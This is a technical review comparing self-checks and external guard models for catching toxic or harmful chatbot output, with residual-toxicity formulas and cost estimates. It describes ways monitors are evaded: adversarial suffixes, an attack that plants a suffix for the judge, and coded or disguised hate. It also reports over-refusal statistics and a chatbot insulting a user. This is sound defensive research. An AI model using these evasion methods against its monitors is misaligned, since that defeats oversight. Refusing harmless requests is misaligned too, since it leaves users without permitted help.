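| Judge | Vicuna's answers, with suffix | Vicuna's answers, no suffix | Mistral's answers, with suffix | Mistral's answers, no suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 91.4 | 87.3 | 84.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4 | 93.9 | 95.3 | 86.2 | 81.6 |
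| Llama Guard 2 | 83.6 | 95.3 | 77.2 | 82.1 |
| Azure | 44.6 | 83.7 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| OpenAI moderation | 17.7 | 93.5 | 20.0 | 60.9 |

(The paper also reports that 83% of attacks on Vicuna got past Llama Guard 2 in this setting, but an F1 of 83.6 rules that out.)

Without the suffix, Llama Guard 2 did as well as GPT-4 or slightly better, and clearly better than Vicuna. The evidence in favour of self-evaluation therefore comes from attacked text. Brown and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made Llama Guard 2 more likely to misjudge text that looks unnatural.

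"Self-evaluation" is also a loose name for these tests, since only Vicuna judging Vicuna's answers counts as self-monitoring in the table. The paper also reports results for Llama 2 judging its own attacked answers, with an F1 of only 53.4, compared with 84.9 for Llama Guard 2. The 53.4 is doubtful because the paper lists identical scores for Llama 2 and Llama 3 in all nine cells, which suggests a copying error. The scores also appear to penalise a judge for flagging a refusal, even though flagging one does no harm when the software replaces it with another refusal.

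The judges may have reacted partly to the gibberish suffixes rather than to the harm. When given only the request, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 flagged every harmless request that carried a trained suffix, and GPT-4 flagged 68% of them. Without a suffix, none of the four flagged more than 2% of the harmless requests.

Self-evaluation was also vulnerable to attacks that targeted the judge. In one attack, the request told the chatbot to copy a second suffix into its answer, where the judge would read it. When Vicuna judged only the answer, it stopped none of these attacks, and 67% succeeded. When it also saw the request, 21% succeeded, compared with 28% for Llama Guard 2.

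### Why the two studies disagree

Perspective was the best monitor in Ling and Chen's study but among the worst in Brown and colleagues' study, mainly because the two studies measured different things. Ling and Chen measured toxicity on Perspective's own scale. Brown and colleagues measured harm, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of a list of refusal words, whatever its tone.

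The attacks also differ in how they are made. An adversarial suffix is found by a search that targets the model as it writes an answer, so it may not work when the same model is judging. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) reports that a model attends more to the harmful parts of a request when it judges than when it writes, which may be one reason. Examples of compliance are written in ordinary language, and a model that reads them before judging may follow them again.

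Finally, Brown and colleagues blocked flagged answers, while Ling and Chen regenerated them. Regeneration sometimes fails, so the same monitor would look better in Brown and colleagues' design.

Later work supports the idea that trained classifiers struggle with unfamiliar text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. All ten were much less accurate on new prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks, and the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suspects that the guards had seen some of the public prompts in training.

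General models can catch attacks that fool a small classifier, but their detection rates vary widely. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports testing 19 general models on 49 harmful prompts with suffixes built to fool one such classifier. The weakest model flagged 49% of the prompts and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.5, flagged 96%. This test favours the general models because the suffixes weren't designed to fool them.

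A guard's results can also change when only the attack changes. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter guard cut the success rate of one kind of attack on Vicuna from 74% to 3%, but a different kind got past it 19% of the time.

### A later comparison with an independent grader

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of monitor on six open models and used GPT-4o-mini to grade the results. The self-monitor was Self-Exam, the method from *LLM Self Defense*, and the external monitor was Llama Guard, apparently the original 2023 version. The table gives the share of unsafe XSTest requests that the system did not refuse.

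| Model | No defence | Self-Exam | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 16.0% | 20.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1% | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 25.6% | 25.5% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 31.5% | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Average | 18.5% | 16.8% | 17.7% |

Neither monitor helped much, and they differed by less than one point on average. A monitor that only blocks answers can't make a model accept more unsafe requests, yet the measured acceptance rate for both DeepSeek and Gemma was about two points higher with Llama Guard than with no defence. Those increases must come from fresh answers or inconsistent grading, so a one-point difference between the monitors doesn't show that either is better.

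The monitors differed more on harmless requests. Self-Exam raised the average rate of full refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts from 4.5% to 12.8%. For Qwen2, the rate was 8.0% without a defence, 21.6% with Self-Exam and 8.4% with Llama Guard. For Mistral, the corresponding rates were 0.4%, 4.8% and 0.8%.

On XSTest, Self-Exam therefore seems to have done little better than blocking answers at random. It stopped about 9% of the answers to unsafe requests that had got through (1.8 of 18.5 points) and about 9% of the answers to harmless ones (8.3 of 95.5 points). XSTest is an especially hard test, though, and on ordinary requests Self-Exam raised full refusals only from 2.1% to 4.3%.

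Although Llama Guard had a low refusal rate elsewhere, Llama 3.1's accuracy with it fell from 53% to 15% on health exam questions and from 31% to 9% on law questions. Self-Exam left both almost unchanged. The guard may have blocked medical and legal answers, or the test may have been faulty, since accuracy fell to nearly the same levels with several unrelated defences.

The grader also looked for refusals rather than judging whether an answer was harmful. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026), one author read 40 answers that a small Qwen model had given to harmful prompts and found that six were safe. A monitor is right to pass such an answer, but a grader that looks only for refusals would mark it as a failure.

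These results are much less favourable to self-monitoring than Phan and colleagues' comparison, in which self-checking came close to the best external guardrail. The comparison of SentGuard with general models also found only a small gap between GPT-5.5 and the best guards on full answers. However, Phan and colleagues used a larger model and a different method, with checks during writing.

### The choice of guard and grader

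Which guard is used can matter more than whether a guard or the model itself does the checking. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) compared three guards with human labels on 1,440 answers from Arabic language models. Qwen3Guard was right on 84.7% of answers, Llama Guard 4 on 65.3% and PolyGuard on 59.0%. Calling every answer safe would have been right on 57.6%. A study that used PolyGuard as its only external monitor could therefore make even a weak self-check look good by comparison.

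The same guards gave very different results when they acted as graders. On the full benchmark, Qwen3Guard in strict mode rated 19.8% of the model Karnak 1's answers as unsafe, compared with 8.8% for Llama Guard 4 and 0.8% for PolyGuard. PolyGuard also ranked Karnak 1 as the safest of three models, while the other two guards ranked it as the least safe. An independent grader therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison unless someone has checked it against human labels on similar text.

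A majority vote of the three guards was right on only 67.8% of answers, much worse than Qwen3Guard alone. The two weaker guards usually missed the same unsafe answers and outvoted Qwen3Guard.

### Newer evidence on toxicity

All these comparisons except Ling and Chen's measure harm in general. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* reports a later test of whether models can recognise toxicity, using labelled sentences from ToxiGen.

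| Model | Acceptable sentences flagged | Toxic sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 46.4% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.1% | 0% |

The newer models of 7 or 8 billion parameters made few mistakes, so Vicuna's poor performance does not reliably indicate what a model of that size can do now. But a model can judge other writers' sentences more easily than its own answers.

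*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* also compares self-detection with a method that relies on Perspective, but as ways of making training data rather than as runtime checks. Each method turned the same 6,000 prompts into pairs of toxic and cleaned-up text, and the researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each set. The share of toxic answers fell from 26.8% to 14.4% with the Perspective-based method and to 11.4% with self-detection. Perspective also graded the results, so any bias from using it twice should have favoured the Perspective-based method. But the two methods also rewrote the text differently, so better rewriting could explain the gap just as well as better detection.

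An operator can compare the two monitors on its own chatbot without most of these problems. It would save a few thousand drafts and run both monitors on the same ones, which removes chance differences between runs. People who don't know either verdict would then label every draft that at least one monitor flagged, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many toxic drafts both missed. Scoring the drafts before any regeneration keeps detection separate from rewriting, so a bad second answer doesn't count against the monitor.

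## What a single detection pass misses

In Ling and Chen's experiment, 5% of the answers Vicuna delivered to plain prompts were toxic even with a monitor that caught every toxic first answer, because the software sent out replacements without checking them. An ordinary monitor also misses some toxic first answers, and it misses some kinds of toxicity far more often than others.

### The residual toxicity formula

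With one-shot regeneration, the share of delivered answers that are toxic is

residual toxicity = *p*(1 − *r*) + *p·r·q* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*q₀*

Here *p* is the share of first answers that are toxic, *r* is the monitor's recall and *f* is its false-positive rate. A replacement is toxic with probability *q* if the first answer was toxic and *q₀* if the first answer was acceptable.

The term *p*(1 − *r*) covers toxic first answers that the monitor misses and users receive. The monitor catches the other toxic answers, a share *p·r* of all answers, but some of their replacements are also toxic, which gives *p·r·q*. The last term covers false alarms in which the software replaces an acceptable answer with a toxic one.

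This example uses Vicuna's 27.5% for *p*, the 18% estimated from the same experiment for *q*, and an assumed recall of 90%, and it ignores false alarms. Toxic answers that the monitor misses make up 27.5% × 10% = 2.75% of delivered answers, and toxic replacements make up 27.5% × 90% × 18% = 4.46%. In total, about 7.2% of delivered answers are toxic, and roughly three-fifths of those are unchecked replacements.

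The table compares this with blocking, and with a second check that refuses the request if it flags the replacement.

| Response to a flag | Toxic first answers missed | Toxic replacements delivered | Residual toxicity | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block at once | 2.75% | – | 2.75% | 24.8% |
| Regenerate once, no second check | 2.75% | 4.46% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Regenerate once, second check with 90% recall | 2.75% | 0.45% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
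| Regenerate once, second check with 50% recall | 2.75% | 2.23% | 5.0% | 2.2% |

A better monitor can't make up for the missing second check. Even with perfect recall, one-shot regeneration would leave about 5.0% toxic outputs (27.5% × 18%), more than blocking leaves at 90% recall. Adding a second check at 90% recall brings the toxic rate within half a percentage point of blocking's and lets the system answer about 21 more requests per 100 than blocking does.

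### Realistic values for recall and false alarms

A good guard model can realistically reach 90% recall, at least for harm in general. *TRACE* (2026) reports tests of 18 guards on reasoning models' answers. One of the more balanced guards missed 10.6% of unsafe final answers and wrongly flagged 14.8% of safe ones.

But a monitor's recall depends on the text it reads. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a small open guard that scores each token as the chatbot writes it. On six English test sets, the guard caught 80.5% of harmful answers overall and wrongly flagged 14.3% of safe ones. With the same thresholds, it missed 6.4% of the harmful answers in XSTest and 30.1% of those in WildGuardTest. In the Vicuna example, that difference would raise residual toxicity from 6.4% to 11.7%. Some of the apparent misses may be mislabelled test answers, since the researchers traced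 19.4% of an intermediate version's errors to wrong labels.

HaloGuard's policy also treats a rude answer as safe if it gives no dangerous help. If an operator installed it to stop insults, its recall would therefore be far below any of these figures.

The false-alarm term is small in the Vicuna example, about 0.5 percentage points if the monitor wrongly flags 14.8% of acceptable answers and 5% of their replacements are toxic. False alarms cause a larger share of the residual toxicity when toxic first answers are rare. If one first answer in 1,000 is toxic, the false-positive rate is 5%, and a needless replacement is as likely to be toxic as any first answer, the three terms are 0.010%, 0.016% and 0.005%. False alarms then cause about a sixth of the residual toxicity.

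The last term can be the only nonzero one. Without a defence, Llama-3 gave no toxic answers to plain prompts, so *p* was zero. With self-checks, 2.5% of the delivered answers were toxic because the checks repeated toxic words.

### Why a second check may catch less

The drop from 90% to 50% recall in the last row of the table can happen without any change to the monitor. Suppose 80% of toxic first answers contain obvious abuse, which the monitor always catches, and 20% are veiled insults, which it catches half the time. Its overall recall is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. When the software prompts the model for a non-toxic replacement, the model may remove the swearing but still insult the reader indirectly. If every toxic replacement is a veiled insult, the same monitor catches only half of them.

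An operator can check for this by labelling a sample of replacements separately from first answers. If recall is much lower on the replacements, using a different monitor for the second check will probably help more than running the same one again.

Checking replacements also does not catch toxic first answers that the monitor has already passed. Catching those requires a second monitor that reads the first answers too. If that monitor had 90% recall and made its mistakes independently of the first, the two together would miss only 1% of toxic answers, and the 2.75% in the table would fall to about 0.3%. If it caught only half of what the first monitor missed, the 2.75% would fall to 1.4%.

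Different guards' errors are unlikely to be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Combining two good guards built on the same model family may therefore give less protection than you would expect from their separate scores.

Using a different model for the second pass helps somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured the share of all findings that two reviews had in common. This overlap was 52.2% when the same model reviewed twice and between 37% and 46% when two different models did. If both reviews report equally many findings, a second review by the same model adds about 31% more findings, and one by a different model adds 37% to 46%. The study covered defects rather than toxicity, and its overlap figures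 include findings that may be wrong.

A second judge of a different kind can still miss what the first one missed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialised decision models at grading work against written criteria. The two kinds made many of the same mistakes, so passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including overly literal reading and shared training, but their data can't separate them.

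Monitors can share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is acceptable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) proposes finding some of these errors without human labels by looking for contradictions that several models share. This method can't find an error that all the models make consistently, and missing a slur that no monitor has learned would probably be such an error.

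More monitors also mean more false alarms. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of layered defences, the strictest of seven defences refused 39% of harmless test prompts, while 60% drew a refusal from at least one of the seven. Had the refusals been independent, the figure would have been 81%. Overlap between the defences kept this number down, so a monitor that makes different mistakes may catch more toxic text but also refuse good answers that the others would have passed. (The saving from overlap disappeared when the researchers tested the assembled defence.)

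### Text added after the check

Any text the software adds after the last check reaches the user unchecked, however good the monitor is. The main example is a replacement for a flagged output that is not checked itself. Skipping later checks usually made Hu and colleagues' CARE method less safe.

A monitor that reads only the beginning of an answer also misses some harmful outputs. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested guards on partial answers and scored them by AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Guards trained on full answers reached 85% to 95% of their full-answer score after reading about a third of the answer. Most of the evidence therefore comes early, but an operator who stopped checking there would miss the rest.

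Toxicity may appear late in an answer more often than dangerous help does. Of the 144,721 unsafe answers in HaloGuard's main training set, only 2.2% began with any safe text. Models without much safety training tend to start helping immediately. An insult can come at the end of an answer as easily as at the start, as when a chatbot explains a formula correctly and then adds that a child could have worked it out.

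A single pass can also miss part of a very long answer. HaloGuard was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, so for longer answers it checks one stretch from the beginning and another from the end. Together these cover about twice the training length. If an answer is longer than that, the text between them goes unchecked.

A second pass closes this gap better than the others, because the monitor may be able to recognise the toxic text once it reads it. The second pass has to run after the software has added any rewrite, apology or translation, so that it checks the exact text the user will see. It also has to finish before the software shows any of that text.

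### Insults without toxic words

A monitor can read a whole answer and still miss an insult that contains no abusive words, though detectors do fairly well on open hatred. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier test of hate-speech detectors on text written by language models. Perspective caught 87.3% of the hateful texts and OpenAI's current moderation model caught 85.4%, although the researchers had chosen each detector's threshold to suit the test data.

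Both detectors did much worse on text from GPT-4 than on text from the older GPT-3.5. Perspective's F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.61. Part of the fall is due to the lower share of hateful texts, which was 72% for GPT-3.5 and 30% for GPT-4. That difference alone would lower the F1 score of a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate from 0.93 to 0.84. The rest of the fall suggests that hateful and harmless texts are harder to tell apart when GPT-4 writes them.

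Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, tested whether hatred is detected when it is only implied. They had a model rewrite each of 4,745 hateful posts as an argument that leads to the same conclusion without stating it. For example, the text might say that groups which increase crime harm the community and that a certain group has increased crime in town, leaving the reader to conclude that the group should be expelled.

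They also made two subtler versions of each argument. One replaces the group's name with a coded reference, and the other rewrites the argument as an ordinary-looking social media post with disclaimers, such as a denial of prejudice. The table shows how often some of the 12 systems tested labelled the text hateful.

| System | Original posts | Implied in an argument | Coded group name | Disguised as an ordinary post |
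|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 57.9% | 27.7% | 70.8% | 42.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82.2% | 61.1% | 37.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| HateRoBERTa, a small classifier | 68.9% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

The averages exaggerate the problem somewhat. When three people reviewed a sample, the majority found a hateful message in 85% of the arguments, 76% of the coded versions and only 64% of the disguised posts. A monitor that agreed perfectly with that majority would have scored about 64% on the disguised posts. GPT-5 mini scored not far below that, but Llama Guard missed nearly all of them.

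Su and colleagues did not measure false alarms, so Gemma's high scores may partly reflect a tendency to flag too much. The texts are also arguments about social groups, and some resemble political opinions that an operator might not want to block. The test doesn't measure detection of a sneer at the user's intelligence, which is a different kind of implied insult.

To find out why the systems failed, Su and colleagues gave three general models the missing step of the argument. With that step added, Qwen3 4B's detection rate on the disguised posts rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise hatred but fail to work out what the text implies. This is plausible, but the added step was often an openly hostile claim, such as that the group harms the community, and a model could have flagged the post for that sentence alone. GPT-OSS-20B often reasons before giving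 a verdict, yet it flagged only 10.7% of the disguised posts, far fewer than the smaller Gemma.

Methods that prevent toxicity instead of detecting it have a similar weakness. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, a replication study from May 2026, tested DExperts on GPT-2. DExperts steers the choice of each token with two extra models, one trained on non-toxic comments and one on toxic comments:

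new probability ∝ base probability × (non-toxic model's probability / toxic model's probability)^*α*

DExperts makes a word less likely when the toxic model favours it, and *α*, set to 1.5 in the study, controls by how much. On ordinary prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, it reduced the toxic share of GPT-2's continuations from 4.2% to 0.0%. On prompts from ToxiGen, which express prejudice without slurs, 1.5% of continuations were toxic with DExperts. These included stereotypes presented as facts, coded language and compliments that implied an insult. The researchers suggest that the toxic model had learned from openly abusive comments and had seen too little of this kind of text.

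The 1.5% may be too low, because Perspective, which graded the results, often misses implied hatred. We also can't tell how much protection DExperts gave, since the study has no figure for GPT-2 without DExperts on the same prompts. The ToxiGen continuations could be up to 30 tokens long instead of 20, which gave the model more chances to write something toxic.

Running the same monitor again would do little about implied insults. An operator needs a monitor trained on them, or a capable general model instructed to consider what the text implies. A cheaper option may be to compare the existing monitor's internal representation of a text with those of labelled examples, which requires no retraining. In *HatePrototypes* (2025), this raised the score of the monitor BLOOMz-Guard on one collection of implicit hate from 49.5 to 60.9 out of 100, which is still poor.

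Lowering the threshold is a riskier remedy. In one of Becker and colleagues' tests, with the threshold chosen to give the best overall F1 score, Perspective flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and 508 harmless ones, including some in which the speaker was glad to be gay.

Deliberate evasion makes monitors miss more, and Becker and colleagues found OpenAI's current moderation model only slightly more resistant to it than its predecessor.

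### Languages the monitor handles badly

A monitor may also miss toxicity that would be obvious to any speaker of the language. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that methods which work in English routinely do worse in languages with little training data or complex word forms. Safety training based on English preferences can cause a model to misjudge what is acceptable in another culture.

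The test set for the multilingual version of HaloGuard has the same 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages, so its results can be compared directly across languages. The table shows its error rates for four of them. The last two columns show the results of putting its recall into the residual toxicity formula, using *p* and *q* from the Vicuna example and ignoring false alarms.

| Language | Harmful answers missed | Safe answers flagged | Residual toxicity, no second check | Residual toxicity, with a second check |
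|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Arabic | 7.4% | 6.2% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Thai | 12.0% | 10.0% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Hindi | 22.2% | 12.8% | 10.0% | 7.0% |

The second check removes three-quarters of the residual toxicity in English but less than a third in Hindi. Most of what remains in Hindi consists of first answers that the monitor passed, which the second check does not cover.

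The guard both misses more harmful answers and flags more safe ones in Hindi than in English, so a new threshold wouldn't fix both errors. Lowering the threshold would reduce the misses but cause even more false alarms. The operator needs a monitor that better separates harmful answers from safe ones in Hindi, and needs to measure its error rates in that language.

The gap between languages may be wider in use than on this test. The developers generated some of the guard's training data from its failures on the same test, which probably improved its scores. Each training example was also in a single language, so the guard was trained on little text that mixes Hindi and English in one sentence. The measured errors also cover harmful content in general, not just toxicity. Insults depend more on idiom than weapon-making instructions do, so the gap could be even larger for a toxicity monitor.

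### Meaning that depends on the conversation

Some toxic answers look harmless without the earlier conversation. Suppose a user mentions that classmates mock them by calling them "Professor", and ten messages later the chatbot begins an answer with "Well, Professor". No monitor could recognise the insult from that answer alone. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) separates context-dependent hatred from the shallow and targeted kinds of implicit hate, and argues that detectors should not process them all in the same way.

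Giving the monitor the user's request supplies some of that context, but the monitor may then base its verdict on the request instead of the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of answers. Each pair responded to a single request, with one answer that stayed safe and one that turned harmful partway through. An early version of HaloGuard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer. A guard that based its verdicts on the answers would have made that mistake in a few pairs, so the researchers conclude that this one relied mostly on the request.

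This habit makes toxicity especially hard to catch, because a chatbot can insult a user who has asked for nothing objectionable. In the Yuanbao case, the chatbot replied "Get lost" to a user who had asked it to debug some code.

This tendency came from the training data, in which nearly every harmful answer was harmful from its first word. Lenin and colleagues corrected it by training a copy of the guard on 106,043 new answers, pairing safe and harmful answers to the same request, and then averaging the weights of the original and the copy. False alarms across the six English test sets fell from 1,465 to 912, but the averaging undid some of the correction. In an earlier round of training, recall on harm that began partway through an answer was 72.6% for the retrained copy alone and 47.6% for the averaged model.

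Other guards have the same bias. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for Southeast Asian languages, compares verdicts on the same answers with and without the user's request. Including a harmful request made the guard more likely to flag an answer, whether or not the answer was harmful, while including a safe request changed little. A request alone is a poor guide to whether the answer is harmful. In the study of partial answers, which covers 41,944 exchanges with seven models, at least 93% of the answers to malicious requests were safe. Guards trained on that data had AUPRC scores of up to 0.885 when given the answer, and between 0.05 and 0.51 when given only the request.

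An operator can run a version of HaloGuard's test for toxicity by pairing each of a few hundred requests, some friendly and some hostile, with both a polite and a rude answer. If a monitor flags both answers to the hostile requests and neither answer to the friendly ones, it is classifying the request instead of the answer.

A monitor needs to see the earlier messages to catch insults that depend on them. On the misuse benchmark, Gemma caught more attacks when it saw the whole conversation instead of only the latest message. *Conf-Guard* (2026) describes a way to check the whole conversation before the user sees the next answer. The chatbot writes the answer, the detector judges the conversation with that answer included, and the software ends the conversation at the previous turn if the detector finds it unsafe.

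Using more conversation history does not always improve detection. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested a detector that looks for hidden intent in users' messages. The detector worked best on Llama 3.1 8B when it scored each message separately and took the highest score, but on Qwen2.5 7B it worked best with the accumulated history. The researchers recommend choosing the amount of history separately for each model family, and testing on harmless conversations that are as long as the harmful ones.

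Irrelevant text can also change a verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) examines guards that read the documents a chatbot has retrieved to help it answer. Adding harmless Wikipedia articles made the guards more likely to judge users' requests safe, which removed some false alarms but also made them miss unsafe content. When the researchers examined 50 changed verdicts on chatbot answers, 62% had gone from right to wrong. A toxicity monitor should therefore read the earlier messages but not the retrieved documents, unless the operator's own tests show that the documents help.

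## What each design costs in computation and waiting time

Most remedies for what a single detection pass misses, such as a second check, a more capable judge or more of the conversation as context, need extra computation. For one-shot regeneration, the average cost per request is

expected cost = *G* + *C* + *f* × *R*

*G* is the computation needed to generate the first answer, *C* the computation needed to check it, *f* the share of answers the monitor flags, and *R* the computation needed to generate a replacement. Checking the replacements too adds *f* × *C*. With blocking, *R* is close to zero.

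### A worked example

Companies that rent out models charge more for each token the model writes than for each token it reads. Suppose reading a token costs 1 unit and writing one costs 5. Generating a 300-token answer to a 500-token prompt then costs 500 + 300 × 5 = 2,000 units.

A judge checks the answer by reading it with the prompt and a 100-token instruction, then writing a five-token verdict. The table shows how much computation this adds to generation under four designs.

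| Check | Calculation | Units | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check in a fresh context | 500 + 300 + 100 + 25 | 925 | 46% |
| Self-check in a fresh context, without the prompt | 300 + 100 + 25 | 425 | 21% |
| Self-check in the same conversation, reusing stored computation at a tenth of the price | 50 + 30 + 100 + 25 | 205 | 10% |
| Guard model at a twentieth of the price per token | 925 / 20 | 46 | 2% |

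To replace a flagged draft, the model reads the prompt, the draft and a 100-token instruction, then writes another 300 tokens, which takes 2,400 units of computation. If the monitor flags 1% of answers, regeneration adds about 1% to the average computation per answer. If it flags 27.5%, the share of Vicuna's answers that were toxic in Ling and Chen's test, regeneration adds 33%.

False alarms also count towards *f*. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is toxic, and the guard has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 5.1% of answers, so regeneration adds about 6% to the computation, more than twice what the guard adds, and nearly all of that goes to replacing good answers. Here an operator would save more computation by reducing false alarms than by finding a guard that uses less.

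### The example at current prices

The five-to-one price ratio is realistic. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from late 2026, gives $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the same prices for Claude Fable 5.2. At these rates, the answer in the example costs 1.6 cents.

The 10% figure for the same-conversation check is too low for an operator who rents a model, because the 500-token prompt is too short to get the discount on stored text. Fable 5.2 stores only prompts of at least 512 tokens, and OpenAI sets the minimum at 1,024 for its recent models. The check therefore costs the same 46% as one in a fresh context. For prompts that are long enough, reading stored text now costs less than a tenth of the normal input price, at a twentieth on GPT-6.2 Astra and a fortieth on Fable 5.2.

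The second rule is that the stored text normally ends with the user's message, so the operator pays for the answer as new input when the software sends it back for checking, even though the model has just written it. If the prompt were slightly longer and qualified for storage on Fable 5.2, the check would cost about 12 units for the prompt and 425 for everything else, or 22% of the cost of generation. Storing the prompt costs a quarter more than reading it normally, which brings the total to 28% unless the operator was already storing it for the user's next message.

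An operator that runs its own model can get closer to 10%, because its software can keep the results of processing the prompt and the answer in memory until the check is done.

By contrast, the guard's price in the example is too high. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small general-purpose model that Anthropic recommends for classification, costs an eightieth as much per token as Fable 5.2. With Haiku as the judge, the check would add only 0.6% to the cost, but the operator would first have to measure how well Haiku detects toxicity.

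### Long verdicts and long policies

A judge that reasons before its verdict uses much more computation than the table suggests. If it writes 200 tokens of reasoning, the figure for the fresh-context check rises from 46% to 96%. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) warn in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* that having a second model examine each answer could double inference time. This is plausible for their design, since their judge was DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, but a guard that writes one word should take far less time. Some current models may not be able to reply with one word without reasoning first. OpenAI's specification page for GPT-6 Astra lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and no setting that turns reasoning off.

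The instructions can also be much longer than 100 tokens. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Uber uses to keep its customer-service agents within their intended tasks and policies. Instructions and policy text make up about 93% of the guard's input. For a 300-token answer, that would mean about 4,000 tokens of such text. Even at a twentieth of the chatbot's price per token, this check would add 11% to the cost. Uber's software stores the computation for the policy text, which is the same for every request. If stored text costs a tenth as much, the added cost falls below 2%.

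### The cheap self-check is the biased one

A model can reuse its stored computation for a token only if all the earlier text stays the same, because the computation depends on that text. A self-check can therefore reuse the computation for an answer only if the answer stays where the model wrote it. Khullar and colleagues found the strongest self-attribution bias when the answer was left in that position.

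An operator who runs its own model therefore has to choose between a self-check that adds about 10% to computing costs and a less biased one, run in a fresh context, that adds 46%. The cheaper check may let more toxic answers reach users.

Operators who rent a model mostly avoid this conflict at current prices. They pay full price for the answer in either case, so a same-conversation check costs 425 units plus the cost of the prompt, while a fresh-context check of the answer alone costs 425. The fresh-context check is always slightly cheaper and also avoids the bias. However, the judge doesn't see the user's request, so it can't recognise an insult that depends on it.

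Including the whole conversation in a fresh context costs more as the conversation grows. With a 5,000-token prompt and the same 300-token answer, the full check adds 83% to the cost of generation, while checking the answer alone adds less than 7%. A compromise is to include only the last few messages.

A guard can reuse computation without keeping the answer in the chatbot's conversation, because the part worth storing is the guard's own policy text. An activation probe doesn't face this trade-off either, and it adds almost no computation.

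### Average delay and the flagged user's delay

Averages hide most of the delay from regeneration, because it falls on a few users. If the software holds back each answer until the check ends, then

average wait = writing time + checking time + *f* × rewriting time

but a user whose answer is flagged waits for the full sum, with no *f* to shrink it.

Suppose the chatbot writes 80 tokens per second, so that a 300-token answer takes 3.75 seconds, and each check takes 0.1 seconds. Most users wait 3.85 seconds. A user whose answer is flagged waits 7.6 seconds, or 7.7 if the software also checks the replacement. When the monitor flags 1% of answers, the average wait is 3.89 seconds, compared with 3.85 without regeneration, and the 95th percentile (the wait that 95% of users don't exceed) doesn't change. When it flags 27.5%, the average rises to 4.88 seconds, still well below the wait for a flagged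 answer. An operator should therefore measure the waiting time for flagged answers separately.

Checking a draft as it is written shortens the wait for users whose drafts are flagged. If a monitor stops the draft after 100 of its 300 tokens, the user waits about 5.1 seconds instead of 7.6, and the operator doesn't have to generate the other 200 tokens. However, if the chatbot has to pause for each check, every user waits slightly longer. Wei and colleagues measured ADTGuard at 2.3 milliseconds (ms) per token with one request at a time, which would add about 0.7 seconds to a 300-token answer.

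The software could also generate a spare answer alongside the first, so that a replacement is ready if the monitor flags the first. This nearly removes the extra wait but adds about 75% to the computation for every request, even if the model reads the prompt only once. Voting defences generate several answers and choose the safest. Jaiswal and colleagues put the computation for this at three to five times that of a single answer. In their tests, voting stopped fewer jailbreaks than having DeepSeek-R1 judge one answer.

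Reusing stored computation reduces waiting time only slightly for short prompts. In tests reported in OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, it made the first text appear 7% sooner for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 67% sooner for prompts of 150,000 tokens or more.

### Guard latency under load

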